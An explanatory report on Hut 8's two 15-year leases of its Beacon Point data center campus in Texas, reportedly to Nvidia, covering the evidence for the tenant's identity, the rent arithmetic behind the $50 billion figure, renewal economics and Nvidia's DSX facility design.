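# Nvidia's lease of Hut 8's Beacon Point AI campus in Texas

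## The companies, the campus and how the tenant was identified

Beacon Point is a data center campus that Hut 8, a Miami company, is building in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. In May and July 2026, Hut 8 leased the whole campus to one tenant under two 15-year leases, but did not name the tenant. On July 28, the Financial Times reported that it was Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The leases commit the tenant to $19.6 billion in rent over 15 years. The total could reach $50.2 billion if the tenant stays for 30 years.

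Hut 8 started as a bitcoin miner, running specialised computers that earn newly issued bitcoin. Mining needs a lot of cheap electricity. AI data centers need a lot of power too, and Hut 8 now looks for sites with a grid connection, builds on them and rents them out. It has also leased out capacity at River Bend, a campus in Louisiana.

Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models. It mainly sells chips, and its customers usually find the buildings to put them in. It also publishes DSX, a reference design for very large AI data centers that combines its own technology with other manufacturers' equipment. Hut 8 is building Beacon Point to that design, so the announcements mentioned Nvidia from the start, but only as the source of the design.

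The site covers 525 acres, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre*. AEP Texas, the local power-delivery company, has signed an agreement to connect it to the grid, and the engineering firm Jacobs has the construction contract for the first phase. As of July, Hut 8 planned to receive the first grid power in the first quarter of 2027, so Beacon Point is still under construction at the end of 2026.

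### What a data center lease covers

Data center developers mostly measure what they rent out in megawatts (MW), because power is scarcer than floor space. Accounts of this deal give two megawatt figures. *Utility capacity* is the power the grid connection can deliver to the campus, which is 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt. *IT capacity* is the power left for the computers after cooling, electrical losses and reserve, which is 704 MW. The leases are measured in IT capacity.

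The tenant rents a building with power and cooling, but no computers. Bloomberg's first story loosely described the lease as one "to provide computing power", but the tenant, or someone it lets use the building, has to bring the chips. The leases are also *triple-net*, meaning that the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

Each lease has a *base term* of 15 years, to which the tenant is committed, and three *renewal options* of five years each. The tenant alone decides whether to use them.

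Hut 8 describes the tenant as "high-investment-grade". Credit agencies call a borrower *investment-grade* when they think it is unlikely to default. "High" is Hut 8's own addition and presumably means the upper part of the rating scale. The label matters because the lease's value depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying for 15 years.

In the industry, a *neocloud* is a younger cloud company, such as Lambda or CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out Nvidia chips. Most neoclouds have much weaker credit than Nvidia.

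### From the first lease to the Lambda report

Hut 8 (2026) announced the first lease on May 6. It covers 352 MW of IT capacity for 15 years, with rent of $9.8 billion over the base term and up to $25.1 billion with every renewal. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported the same morning that the company had declined to name the tenant. Hut 8's shares rose nearly 30% on the news, according to crypto.news.

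The second lease followed on July 20. It covers another 352 MW for another $9.8 billion, and Hut 8 (2026) said that the same company had signed it, on substantially the same terms. Hut 8 called this the full commercialization of the campus, meaning that it now had a customer for the whole grid connection. The first data hall of the second phase is due in the second quarter of 2028.

Eight days later the Financial Times named Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal. It added that Nvidia could sublease the property to neoclouds that buy its chips.

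On August 31 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would use part of the site and had agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion over six years for about 350 MW in Nueces County. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal* explains that, according to the Journal, Hut 8 builds the data center and leases it to Nvidia, and Lambda installs chips bought from Nvidia and sells the computing to Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with Lambda is separate from Hut 8's lease to Nvidia, so the $35 billion is not part of Hut 8's rent.

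### The evidence that the tenant is Nvidia

Hut 8's releases describe the tenant in terms that fit Nvidia and several other companies. They say that the same company signed both leases and has strong credit. They also say that Hut 8 designed the campus around the tenant's changing requirements, which included redesigning the first data hall to follow Nvidia's DSX plan. This seems to be only weak evidence that the tenant is Nvidia, because any company planning to fill a building with Nvidia chips has a reason to want the design Nvidia recommends for them.

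The deal probably required Hut 8 to keep the tenant's name secret. The Next Web reasoned in July that a developer with such a customer has every commercial reason to publicize it, so a confidentiality clause is the most likely explanation for Hut 8's silence. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the wording used by King & Spalding, the law firm that negotiated the construction contract with Jacobs for Hut 8, which calls the tenant "confidential".

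The same article wrongly says that Hut 8's filings describe the tenant as an "unnamed, investment-grade hyperscaler". The July 20 release does not use the word "hyperscaler"; it says "high-investment-grade company", which could describe Nvidia. "Hyperscaler" would have been evidence against Nvidia, because the term refers to giant cloud operators such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Nvidia is not usually counted among them.

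So the tenant's name comes from reporters. Five sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and the Financial Times attached the name to leases whose size and terms Hut 8 had already published. Reuters tried to check the story the same day but could not immediately verify it, and Hut 8 had not answered a request for comment sent outside business hours (Rajan and Mukherjee, 2026, *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*). An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company was working with partners to speed up the building of AI infrastructure through DSX, but neither confirmed nor denied the lease. The missing denial is weak evidence that Nvidia is the tenant. A company wrongly named in a deal worth up to $50 billion would have good reason to say so, but large companies also decline to comment on true and false stories alike.

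The Wall Street Journal's report of August 31 is the most important addition to the evidence because it made the Journal the second newspaper to say that Nvidia would hold the lease. Nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell whether the papers shared any sources.

Other news organizations found their own sources that week, but none of those sources is cited for Nvidia's lease. Reuters' source, in The Standard's *Anthropic signs US35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia backed Lambda source says*, confirmed the contract between Anthropic and Lambda, the Hut 8 site and the figure of about 350 MW. AFP's source, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*, confirmed a six-year deal with Lambda. Turner, in *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal*, cites a person familiar with the matter for the project's location at Hut 8's data center, but credits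 the claim about Nvidia's lease to the Journal. The Chinese finance portal 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026), which appears to follow Bloomberg's story, cites a source for the deal and the site, and an earlier media report for the lease. Many articles now call Nvidia the leaseholder, but in the coverage cited here the claim goes back to two newspapers.

Unlike the other accounts, The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) identifies Lambda as the leaseholder, with Nvidia securing the capacity through a separate arrangement with Hut 8. That is hard to reconcile with the Journal's reporting that Lambda won the Anthropic contract without having to find or lease the space itself, according to a Quartz story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). Lambda was also a startup then in talks to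 raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, according to 金融界, so it seems a poor match for Hut 8's description of its tenant as "high-investment-grade" and an even less likely party to owe $19.6 billion in rent. The Next Web's article may have confused two contracts. If Nvidia leases from Hut 8 and Lambda subleases from Nvidia, both hold a lease of some kind on the same halls.

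Neither party to the lease confirms it in any of this coverage. When Reuters asked again on August 31, Nvidia, Hut 8, Lambda and Anthropic did not immediately respond. In the summary line of its third-quarter results, published on November 4, Hut 8 (2026) mentions moving "contracted projects toward delivery" but does not name a tenant. A confirmation would most likely appear in the quarterly reports for the periods after the leases, but even those might not settle it. American accounting rules require a company to disclose significant leases that it has signed but not yet begun to use, but they do not require it to name the landlord, so Nvidia could report the commitment without mentioning Hut 8. Without a filing or statement that names the other party, the identification rests on unnamed sources. They are good sources, and Nvidia is very probably the tenant.

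Hut 8 has signed another large lease with an unnamed tenant, which could be confused with the Beacon Point lease. *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (Faisal, 2026) describes a deal announced on December 1 with an unnamed "developer of frontier AI models" at an undisclosed site. That site already has about 200 MW of live grid power. Beacon Point was not due to have any until 2027, and its capacity was fully leased by July, so the December deal is for a different site.

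### What the headline numbers mean

Much of the coverage led with $50 billion and 1 gigawatt. Both figures are real, and both are easy to misread.

| | IT capacity | Utility capacity | Rent over the base term | Rent with every renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lease (May 6) | 352 MW | 500 MW | $9.8 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Second lease (July 20) | 352 MW | 500 MW | $9.8 billion | $25.1 billion |
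| Whole campus | 704 MW | 1,000 MW | $19.6 billion | $50.2 billion |

Hut 8 published most of these figures. The 500 MW for the first lease and the $25.1 billion for the second were each calculated by subtracting the other lease's figure from the campus total.

The leases are worth at most $50.2 billion, and only if the tenant uses all three options on both and stays for 30 years. The tenant has committed to $19.6 billion, or 39% of that, and the other $30.6 billion depends on decisions that nobody has to make until the 2040s. Hut 8 is contracted to receive the $19.6 billion over 15 years and must first deliver the buildings, although The Next Web wrote that it has "actually banked" the money. Both totals include a 3% yearly rise in rent, which is a large part of why the second 15 years would bring in so much more than the first.

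InternetUA's *Nvidia орендує дата-центр у Техасі за $50 мільярдів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story, reports that Nvidia is renting the entire 1-gigawatt complex. The two leases do take up the whole campus, but only 704 MW of that gigawatt is for computing. The lower figure is the right one for estimating how many chips Beacon Point can run, or what the tenant pays per megawatt of computing. Dividing the rent by 1,000 MW makes the space look almost 30% cheaper than it is.

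Hut 8 counts all 949 MW of its AI portfolio as contracted, with 704 MW at Beacon Point and 245 MW at River Bend. The Next Web's July article says that the company has leased 704 of the 949 MW, which wrongly suggests that about a quarter is still available.

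## How the rent adds up to as much as $50 billion

Hut 8 has not published the yearly rent for the Beacon Point leases, but its published figures are enough to calculate it. Each lease covers 352 MW for 15 years and is worth $9.8 billion in total, with a fixed 3% yearly rent increase, called a *rent escalator*.

Hut 8 also expects each lease to average $655 million a year in *net operating income* (NOI), which it defines as lease revenue minus the property costs that the tenant does not reimburse. NOI excludes interest, depreciation and head-office costs, so profit would be much lower.

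The expected NOI over 15 years is $9.8 billion, the same as the rent. An analyst asked about this apparent 100% margin in Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on the day of the first lease. Chief executive Asher Genoot answered that Hut 8 pays only for the building's structural frame and the landscaping, and that more than 99.9% of the rent becomes NOI. For most purposes, then, rent and NOI at Beacon Point can be treated as equal, though the remaining rent, less than $0.7 million a year, seems very little for the upkeep of a building this size, and Hut 8 warns that unforeseen costs may arise.

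### From the first year's rent to $50.2 billion

Call the first year's rent R. The second year's rent is then 1.03 × R, the third year's is 1.03 × 1.03 × R, and so on. Adding up n years gives:

total = R × ((1.03^n − 1) / 0.03)

For 15 years, the part of the formula after R is about 18.6. Dividing $9.8 billion by 18.6 gives a first-year rent of about $527 million. Spread over 352,000 kilowatts of IT capacity and 12 months, that is roughly $125 per kilowatt per month, the unit data center landlords usually use to quote rents.

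By year 15 the annual rent grows to about $797 million, or $189 per kilowatt per month. The $655 million average is almost a quarter higher than the opening rent, and Hut 8 would not collect that much from one lease in a single year until the ninth year.

For 30 years, the multiplier is about 47.6, so the same first-year rent adds up to $25.1 billion, the figure Hut 8 gives for one lease with every renewal. Two leases come to $50.1 billion, below the published $50.2 billion because of rounding. If each base term were worth $9.82 billion rather than exactly $9.8 billion, the formula would reproduce all of these published totals and the $655 million average.

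Hut 8's investor slides are also consistent with the $50 billion figure. According to Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Corporate presentation summary* (2026), NOI from the first lease would average $837 million a year over 30 years, or $25.1 billion in total. Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Transaction presentation summary* (2026) gives $1.67 billion a year for the whole campus.

The match implies that Hut 8 calculated its maximum by assuming that the 3% rises continue through all three renewals. If the rent stayed at its year-15 level, one lease would bring in only $21.8 billion over 30 years. With 2.5% rises after year 15, it would bring in $24.4 billion, which is still too low to match.

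It is less certain that the contract itself fixes the renewal rent this way. Hut 8's quarterly report for the period to June 30, *Form 10-Q* (2026), applies the 3% escalator to the second lease's 15-year initial term. It gives the total with renewals, but no formula for the rent in those years. The press releases don't give a formula either. But The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* describes the renewals as being at pre-agreed terms, with the pricing locked.

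The most natural reading is that the contract locks in the rent for renewals, because a landlord with no agreed price would struggle to publish such an exact maximum. But Hut 8 could also have reached $25.1 billion by assuming that market rents would rise 3% a year, under a contract that resets the rent to the market price at each renewal. If data center rents soar, the tenant benefits from a locked price, while Hut 8 benefits from a reset.

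### What the rent is worth in today's money

A dollar of rent paid in 2055 is worth much less than a dollar paid in 2028, because money received earlier can earn a return in the meantime. To compare them, investors *discount* later payments, shrinking each one by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. A rate of 6% is reasonable here, since it is close to the 6.129% interest on the bonds that finance the first building. With rent growing at 3% and paid at the end of each year, the formula becomes:

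present value = R × (1 − (1.03 / 1.06)^n) / 0.03

For both leases together, counted from the start of rent, the results are:

| Period | Is the tenant committed? | Rent | Value at the start of rent, discounted at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 15 | Yes | $19.6 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Years 16 to 20 | No | $8.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Years 21 to 25 | No | $10.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
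| Years 26 to 30 | No | $11.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| All 30 years | | $50.1 billion | $20.3 billion |

More than a third of the renewal rent falls in the last five years. After discounting, the 15 renewal years are worth about $8 billion and the full 30 years about $20 billion, or two-fifths of the $50 billion headline figure.

Even these figures are somewhat high, because the rent has not started. Hut 8 plans to deliver the first data hall in the third quarter of 2027 and to begin delivering the second phase in 2028. The committed rent was worth a little over $11 billion in July 2026, when the second lease was new, assuming that full rent for each building starts on schedule.

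These values depend heavily on the discount rate. At 8%, the committed rent is worth $10.7 billion when rent begins, and all 30 years are worth $16 billion. The two halves may also warrant different rates. Genoot told analysts that by "high-investment-grade" Hut 8 means a credit rating of AA- or higher, near the top of the scale. Rent owed by such a tenant is probably safer than the bonds, which also carry construction risk, so 6% may slightly undervalue the base term.

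The value of the renewals also depends on how likely they are. If each renewal had a 50% chance, and the tenant could reach the later options only by using the earlier ones, the renewals would add about $2.5 billion to the value of the leases instead of $8 billion. The 50% chance is only an illustration, but a buyer of Hut 8's shares has to make some guess about the odds, and using the $50.2 billion figure means assuming that the tenant will take every renewal.

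Yearly rent increases of 3% also account for much of the $50 billion maximum. Thirty years at the first year's rent would total $31.6 billion for the two leases, and the increases add about $18.5 billion. If prices in general also rose by 3% a year, the increases would only keep the rent's buying power constant.

### What the tenant pays besides rent

Rent is only part of what the tenant pays for the site. Genoot said Hut 8's leases do not expose it to swings in power prices, so the tenant pays for electricity on top of the usual triple-net costs.

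If one phase drew its full 500 MW of utility capacity around the clock, it would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that power would cost about $219 million a year, or two-fifths of the first year's rent. Each $10 change in the price would change the annual cost by about $44 million. Actual use would be lower, since computers do not run at full load all the time.

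The largest missing item is the chips. Genoot relayed a remark from someone who had long run very large data centers, who said that the building costs little compared with the computing inside it and that a late building could leave tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. The remark wasn't an estimate for Beacon Point, but the reported contracts are consistent with it. Rent on one phase would total about $3.4 billion over its first six years, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Lambda for six years of computing on about the same capacity.

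The $50.2 billion is potential rent, not the cost of the data center. The rent has to pay back what Hut 8 will spend on construction.

### How the rent compares with other leases

The closest comparison is Hut 8's River Bend lease, which also runs for 15 years. Genoot said that Beacon Point follows the structure first used at River Bend. Hut 8's portfolio totals imply that the River Bend lease, which covers 245 MW, is worth about $7.0 billion over its base term. If that rent also rises by 3% a year, it starts at about $128 per kilowatt of IT capacity per month, 2% to 3% more than at Beacon Point.

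The deals differ in credit as well as price. At River Bend, Google has given a *backstop*, a stronger company's promise to pay if a weaker tenant does not, according to Hut 8's slides on that lease. At Beacon Point, the tenant's own credit is strong enough without one. A landlord might accept slightly less rent in return for a tenant with strong credit or a larger lease, but a gap of about $3 is too small to prove either explanation.

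The rent can also be checked against the original plan for Beacon Point's first building, which had 224 MW of IT capacity. Genoot put the base-term value of that version at $6.2 billion, which works out at $124 per kilowatt per month in the first year, almost exactly the same as in the final lease. The redesign therefore raised the contract value by $3.6 billion almost entirely by adding capacity, so the tenant seems to be paying for usable power rather than land or floor space.

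The price also stayed the same between May and July. The first lease gave the tenant a *right of first offer* on the rest of the campus, meaning that Hut 8 had to offer it the space before looking elsewhere. The tenant then leased the second half for the same total rent, even though the second building will be ready about nine months later. Since the escalator appears to start afresh with each lease, the second building is very slightly cheaper after allowing for the delay.

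Hut 8's 18-year, $7.2 billion lease of December 1 is harder to compare. If it covers all of the roughly 200 MW of live grid power at its site and also has a 3% escalator, the rent starts at about $128 per kilowatt of *utility* capacity per month, compared with $88 at Beacon Point. Tenants might well pay nearly 50% more for power that is already flowing, but both assumptions could be wrong, so River Bend is a much better guide.

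All three sites belong to the same landlord, so they are limited evidence about the wider market. On the May call, John Todaro, an analyst at Needham & Company, said Hut 8's rents seemed to differ somewhat from those of some listed competitors. Genoot replied that Hut 8 could probably push for another $5 to $10 per kilowatt per month on some deals, but preferred terms that would bring customers back. Over 15 years, that would add $390 million to $790 million, or 4% to 8%, to the rent on a lease the size of one Beacon Point phase. But a chief executive would say something like this about any deal, and Genoot did not say that Beacon Point was one of the cheaper ones.

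### Leaving early and delivering late

The committed $19.6 billion depends on the tenant's duty to keep paying. In May, Genoot described Hut 8's leases as *take-or-pay*, meaning the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the space. He also said they don't allow *termination for convenience*, so the tenant cannot leave just because it no longer wants the building. The second Beacon Point lease was signed after he spoke, but it has substantially the same terms.

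These are strong protections against a fall in demand for AI, but they do not rule out every early exit. Leases for unbuilt data centers often let the tenant cancel if the landlord delivers the building too late or a disaster makes it unusable. A lease that bars the tenant from leaving for convenience can still include both rights.

The remedies for late delivery are less clear. Genoot told analysts that delay damages were "not the issue" and that Hut 8's credibility was, which implies that the company would owe the tenant something for delivering late, but he gave no amounts. Neither press release states a daily charge, a cap on damages or a date after which the tenant may cancel the lease. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which reported the second lease to the US securities regulator, included the July press release but not the lease.

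If rent begins only on delivery, as is usual, each month's delay to a whole phase would push back about $44 million of Hut 8's income, even if it owed no damages. The tenant could lose far more if its chips were ready before the building. A tenant this strong therefore probably negotiated a meaningful remedy for delay, and the size of that remedy is one of the most important terms that Hut 8 has not announced.

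### When the tenant would renew

The first lease's base term should end in about 2042, and the second's in about 2043. Each lease has its own options, so the tenant could keep one building and give up the other.

If the 3% escalator does set the renewal price, the tenant's rent in year 16 will be about $194 per kilowatt per month, or $821 million a year for each building. Whether renewing saves money depends on market rents at the time. If market rents start at Beacon Point's $125 and grow by 5% a year, they would reach about $259, and renewing would save the tenant about $275 million a year per building. If they grow by only 1% a year, they would reach about $145, and the tenant would pay over $200 million a year per building above the market rate. It would then have good reason to leave, or to threaten to leave in order to get a lower rent.

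This makes the options favor the tenant. The tenant would be most likely to use them when the space is worth more than the agreed rent, which is also when Hut 8 could have charged someone else more. When the space is worth less, Hut 8 has to find a new tenant or accept lower rent. So on these terms, Hut 8 can collect at most $50.2 billion, with no guaranteed rent after year 15.

The tenant would also consider the cost of moving, however, because moving thousands of racks of computers takes time and idle chips are costly. If a rival building were $20 per kilowatt per month cheaper, moving there would save the tenant about $420 million over a five-year renewal, which is less than Anthropic reportedly pays Lambda in a month. Computing prices in the 2040s may be very different from today's, but as long as the building remains a small part of the total cost, a tenant should accept a fairly high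 rent to avoid an interruption.

The age of the chips also affects whether the tenant renews. AI chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear, so those installed in 2027 will almost certainly be gone by 2042. If the tenant replaced them every six years, the length of the reported Lambda contract, a third set would arrive after year 12. That set would be only three years old when the base term ended, so the tenant would have a strong reason to renew at least once. With a five-year cycle, the third set would be due for replacement just as the base term ended, and leaving would be much easier.

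New chips may also need a different building. Hut 8's redesign increased the first data hall's IT capacity by 57% because newer Nvidia hardware packs much more power into each rack. The original design was out of date before construction had finished. By 2042 the cooling and electrical systems might need an expensive refit, and Hut 8 has not announced who would pay for it. Whether $194 per kilowatt is a bargain could depend on who does.

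Hut 8 bases its case for renewal on the grid connection, which does not become obsolete as chips do. On the second-quarter earnings call, Hut 8 (2026) described electricity as the scarce resource and AI as its most valuable current use. Genoot said, "Applications change, customer demand changes, technology changes." A tenant that left Beacon Point would have to find another gigawatt of power elsewhere. If that is as hard in 2042 as it is now, the tenant will probably stay.

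But in fifteen years, utilities could build new lines and power stations, and chips could do far more work with each megawatt. If power became plentiful, Hut 8 would still own a working connection, but it could no longer charge a scarcity price for it. Genoot's view that customers and technology will change is a good reason for a landlord to value flexibility rather than count on one tenant for 30 years.

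The first renewal therefore looks much more likely than the last. The final option on the second lease would run until about 2058, when the building would be 30 years old.

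## How a planned bitcoin site became an AI campus

Hut 8 first planned Beacon Point for bitcoin mining and secured the grid connection with its mining affiliate, American Bitcoin, in mind as a customer. It switched to AI before any mining began there. AI required a very different building, but Hut 8 kept the power connection, usually the hardest part of a data center to obtain.

### From mining company to landlord

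Hut 8 still mined bitcoin for itself when Asher Genoot became chief executive in February 2024. In 2025 it moved its mining business into American Bitcoin, which it described to investors as a vehicle for accumulating bitcoin (Hut 8, 2025). American Bitcoin went public that September. Hut 8 owns a majority of the company, although Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings* calls it a wholly owned subsidiary.

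American Bitcoin now buys the mining machines, and Hut 8 rents it sites with power. About 700 MW of Hut 8's infrastructure served American Bitcoin in August 2026. On Hut 8's May earnings call, Genoot said the leases are five-year triple-net and that Hut 8 recovers 20% to 25% of its building costs each year. Bitcoin's price still affects Hut 8's results after the split, because they include American Bitcoin's. Unrealized losses on digital assets were the main cause of Hut 8's $253 million net loss in the first quarter of 2026.

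Hut 8 calls its approach "power-first". It looks for a site with access to a large amount of electricity, secures the land and the grid connection, and then looks for the most valuable use. "We don't underwrite applications. We underwrite scarce power," Genoot said on Hut 8's August call. To *underwrite* a site means to judge that it would pay off on stated assumptions. At Beacon Point, Hut 8 assumed a bitcoin tenant because it was not sure the location would suit AI.

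Genoot overstates the case in arguing that this fallback let Hut 8 develop the site in a "risk-free manner" while it looked for an AI customer. A majority-owned affiliate is a weaker fallback than an independent tenant, since Hut 8's shareholders would bear much of the loss if mining turned unprofitable. American Bitcoin would also have had to more than double its use of Hut 8's power to fill a gigawatt, and Genoot said in May that it was not trying to grow very aggressively. The fallback might therefore have covered only part of the campus. But Hut 8 probably had little money at stake at that point. At River Bend, it had put in only 2.5% of the total investment before the lease was signed.

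Genoot also stresses that Beacon Point and River Bend were both *greenfield* sites, meaning undeveloped land, rather than converted bitcoin mines. Hut 8 therefore did not have to adapt old buildings to new machines. It still has its mining sites, which it could offer to AI tenants later. The lease of December 1 may be the first such case, because that site already has live power. If that power has been serving miners, Hut 8 is now converting a mine.

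### What an AI hall needs that a mining shed does not

Bitcoin miners and AI companies both want large amounts of cheap electricity soon. In the United States, more than 200 gigawatts of projects were waiting for grid connections in March, according to Nvidia (2026). An approved connection is therefore valuable to both industries.

Location had been the main doubt. Genoot said that it became "more of a preference rather than a requirement" for AI customers as demand grew. He did not explain why, but tenants short of power cannot be very selective, and much AI work can be done far from users. No user is waiting for a response while a model trains, and a chatbot takes long enough to answer that a few hundredths of a second of network delay hardly matters.

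The buildings have much less in common. Each mining machine guesses at a numerical puzzle independently, and the machines exchange very little data. If one fails, the miner loses only that machine's output, and an hour without power costs an hour's income. A miner can therefore use a simple shed with fans, an ordinary internet connection and little or no backup power, and can switch off when electricity is expensive.

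Training a large AI model takes thousands of GPUs working on one job and constantly exchanging results. A failure in one part can stop the whole job, which then has to restart from its last saved state, or *checkpoint*. A training hall therefore needs a very fast network between all its GPUs, plenty of storage, and dependable power for the equipment the whole job depends on. The GPUs also tend to speed up and pause together, and ASHRAE, a professional society for building engineers, warns that the resulting swings in power demand strain conventional electrical systems. ASHRAE also says that air cooling has reached its practical limits in the densest halls.

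### Nvidia's DSX design

DSX includes layouts for power, cooling and networks, software for running the site, and tools for simulating a building before construction. Developers can adopt only the parts they want. Hut 8 has not published detailed plans for Beacon Point, so the finished campus may differ from Nvidia's standard design.

The design is built around the rack, a cabinet of computers that work closely together. The current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. Nvidia plans for a rack to draw 227 kilowatts (kW) at its highest power setting, roughly the average use of 190 American homes. Sixteen racks make a *scalable unit* of 1,152 GPUs, which the builder repeats until the hall is full.

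In Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, power arrives on transmission lines at more than 100,000 volts. Substation transformers lower it to 34,500 volts for distribution around the campus, and further transformers lower it to 480 volts at the buildings. Large batteries can connect at the 34,500-volt stage to absorb swings in the GPUs' power demand, though the need for them varies by site.

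Nvidia protects the GPUs much less than the *core*, which consists of the main network, storage and control computers. The core has batteries that take over instantly in a power cut and generators that start soon afterwards, with two more generators than it needs. Nvidia's target for the core is 99.999% reliability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. The GPUs have no instant battery backup, and their cooling relies on the water already in the pipes until backup generation starts. The design seems to accept that a power cut may stop the GPUs and that their jobs will resume from a checkpoint. In this respect an AI hall is closer to a mining shed than to a bank's data center, and the approach saves a great deal of backup equipment.

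Nvidia is also changing how power reaches the racks. The grid supplies alternating current, which loses some energy in each of several conversions on its way to the chips. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a move to direct current at 800 volts, which needs fewer conversions. The higher voltage also delivers the same power with less current, so the cables need less copper. Equipment that feeds whole rows of racks this way is due in 2027, which is probably too late for Beacon Point's first hall, but the second building could use it.

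A chain of separate liquid loops cools the chips. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a mixture of water and propylene glycol enters the rack at up to 45°C, flows through metal plates on the chips and leaves at about 55°C. A heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water loop, and outdoor dry coolers (large radiators with fans) release it into the air. The design requires at least 1.5 liters of coolant a minute per kilowatt, or about 340 liters a minute for a 227 kW rack.

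The high water temperature saves energy because outside air can cool the water without refrigeration. But a dry cooler cannot bring water below the outdoor air temperature, and South Texas summers are hot. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, and one in Arizona to need it for much of the year. Beacon Point is probably between the two, so it will need chillers and enough electrical capacity to run them on the hottest days.

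The campus should use very little water. Hofmann (2026) reported in *Beacon Point AI* that Hut 8 had promised, during a Stage 3 drought, to use closed-loop cooling with no municipal water. The promise fits the DSX design, whose dry coolers evaporate no water. Nvidia estimates that conventional cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year. At that rate, 704 MW would require about 1.8 billion gallons a year.

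The control software, Nvidia's Dynamic Power Software, is designed to use power that would otherwise go unused. Operators normally reserve each rack's maximum power at all times, although the racks rarely all reach it together. The software measures how much power each GPU and rack is using, finds the unused part of the reserve, and raises the limits of other racks without exceeding the total. In an example from Nvidia's developer blog, fixed reservations leave 170 kW of a 540 kW budget unused, and sharing that power makes room for another rack.

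Nvidia says this software, combined with warm-water cooling and other measures, could let the same amount of power run up to 40% more GPUs. In tests with Vera Rubin racks answering queries, it cut the power reserved for each rack from 136 to 101 kW without reducing output, which would free enough power for 35% more racks. Nvidia expects training to leave less spare power because it works the GPUs harder. The software was still a developer preview when Nvidia published these results. If it works as well at Beacon Point, the tenant would benefit most. Hut 8 announced the leases by IT capacity, not by number of GPUs, so adding chips within the 704 MW would presumably not raise the rent.

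### Fitting 352 MW into one building

Hut 8's engineers started the redesign that raised the first data hall's IT capacity from 224 to 352 MW. They thought they could fit in much more power for the next generation of chips, and Genoot said they worked out the details with Nvidia. Hut 8 said the redesign used the same land and utility capacity.

Genoot's figures on the May call suggest that the redesign mostly increased density rather than efficiency. He said the 224 MW version needed roughly 300 MW from the grid, and the 352 MW version needs 500 MW.

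| | IT capacity | Utility capacity | Share available to computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hall, original design | 224 MW | about 300 MW | about 75% |
| First hall, final design | 352 MW | 500 MW | 70% |
| River Bend | 245 MW | 330 MW | 74% |

The building's share of the grid connection grew faster than its IT capacity. Hut 8's claim can still be true if "utility footprint" means the campus's 1,000 MW connection, which did not change. The small drop from 75% to 70% may not mean much, since Genoot was speaking loosely and elsewhere in the call mentioned 330 MW for an earlier version.

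At the original density, Hut 8 would have needed three or more buildings to use the full gigawatt, with a combined IT capacity of about 680 to 750 MW. It now needs two, with an IT capacity of 704 MW, so the redesign seems to have added little or no computing power to the campus. The $3.6 billion increase in the first lease's value is also less impressive because much of that rent would otherwise have come from a later building. Hut 8 did, however, secure the rent earlier and from a tenant that had already committed to the campus.

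Using two denser buildings instead of three leaves more land free and probably costs less. It also makes it easier to link large numbers of GPUs, since the fiber connections in Nvidia's main GPU network can be no longer than 500 meters. The largest network size Nvidia lists has 128 scalable units, or 147,456 GPUs, which is probably enough for all of one Beacon Point building to work as a single machine.

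### Where the other 296 MW goes

The campus's utility capacity exceeds its IT capacity by 296 MW. Hut 8 has not published how much of that difference goes to each of cooling, electrical losses and reserve.

Engineers measure overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the total power a data center uses divided by the power its computers use. If Beacon Point used its full 1,000 MW to run 704 MW of computers, its PUE would be 1.42. That would be poor for a new building with warm-water cooling, so much of the 296 MW difference is probably reserve that the campus will seldom use.

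Nvidia's developer blog gives a rough example of how a 100 MW site uses its power. Cooling and other facility overhead take 20 MW, and losses at the racks take 10 MW. Failed jobs, restarts and checkpoints waste another 10 MW, which leaves 60 MW for useful AI work. With the same proportions, a 1,000 MW campus would deliver 800 MW to its racks. Hut 8 promises 704 MW, so it would be holding back nearly 100 MW more than Nvidia's budget requires.

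Such a margin makes sense because Hut 8 has to supply the full 704 MW even on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the chillers are working hardest, and perhaps with some equipment out of service. On a cool night, much of the margin would be idle. Nvidia wants operators to use this seasonal surplus to power GPUs, but Hut 8 has not announced whether the tenant may draw more than 704 MW when the weather allows.

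### How many GPUs the campus can run

The Financial Times wrote that the site could hold "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia's chips. This can be checked against published rack figures. Hut 8 has not named the chips, but Vera Rubin is the most likely choice for a hall due in 2027.

Dividing 704,000 kW by 227 kW per rack gives about 3,100 racks, or 223,000 GPUs. That is slightly too high, because the network, storage and control computers also need power. In an example site that Nvidia describes, they and their cooling take about 9% of the load. Setting aside the same share here reduces the estimate to 204,000 GPUs.

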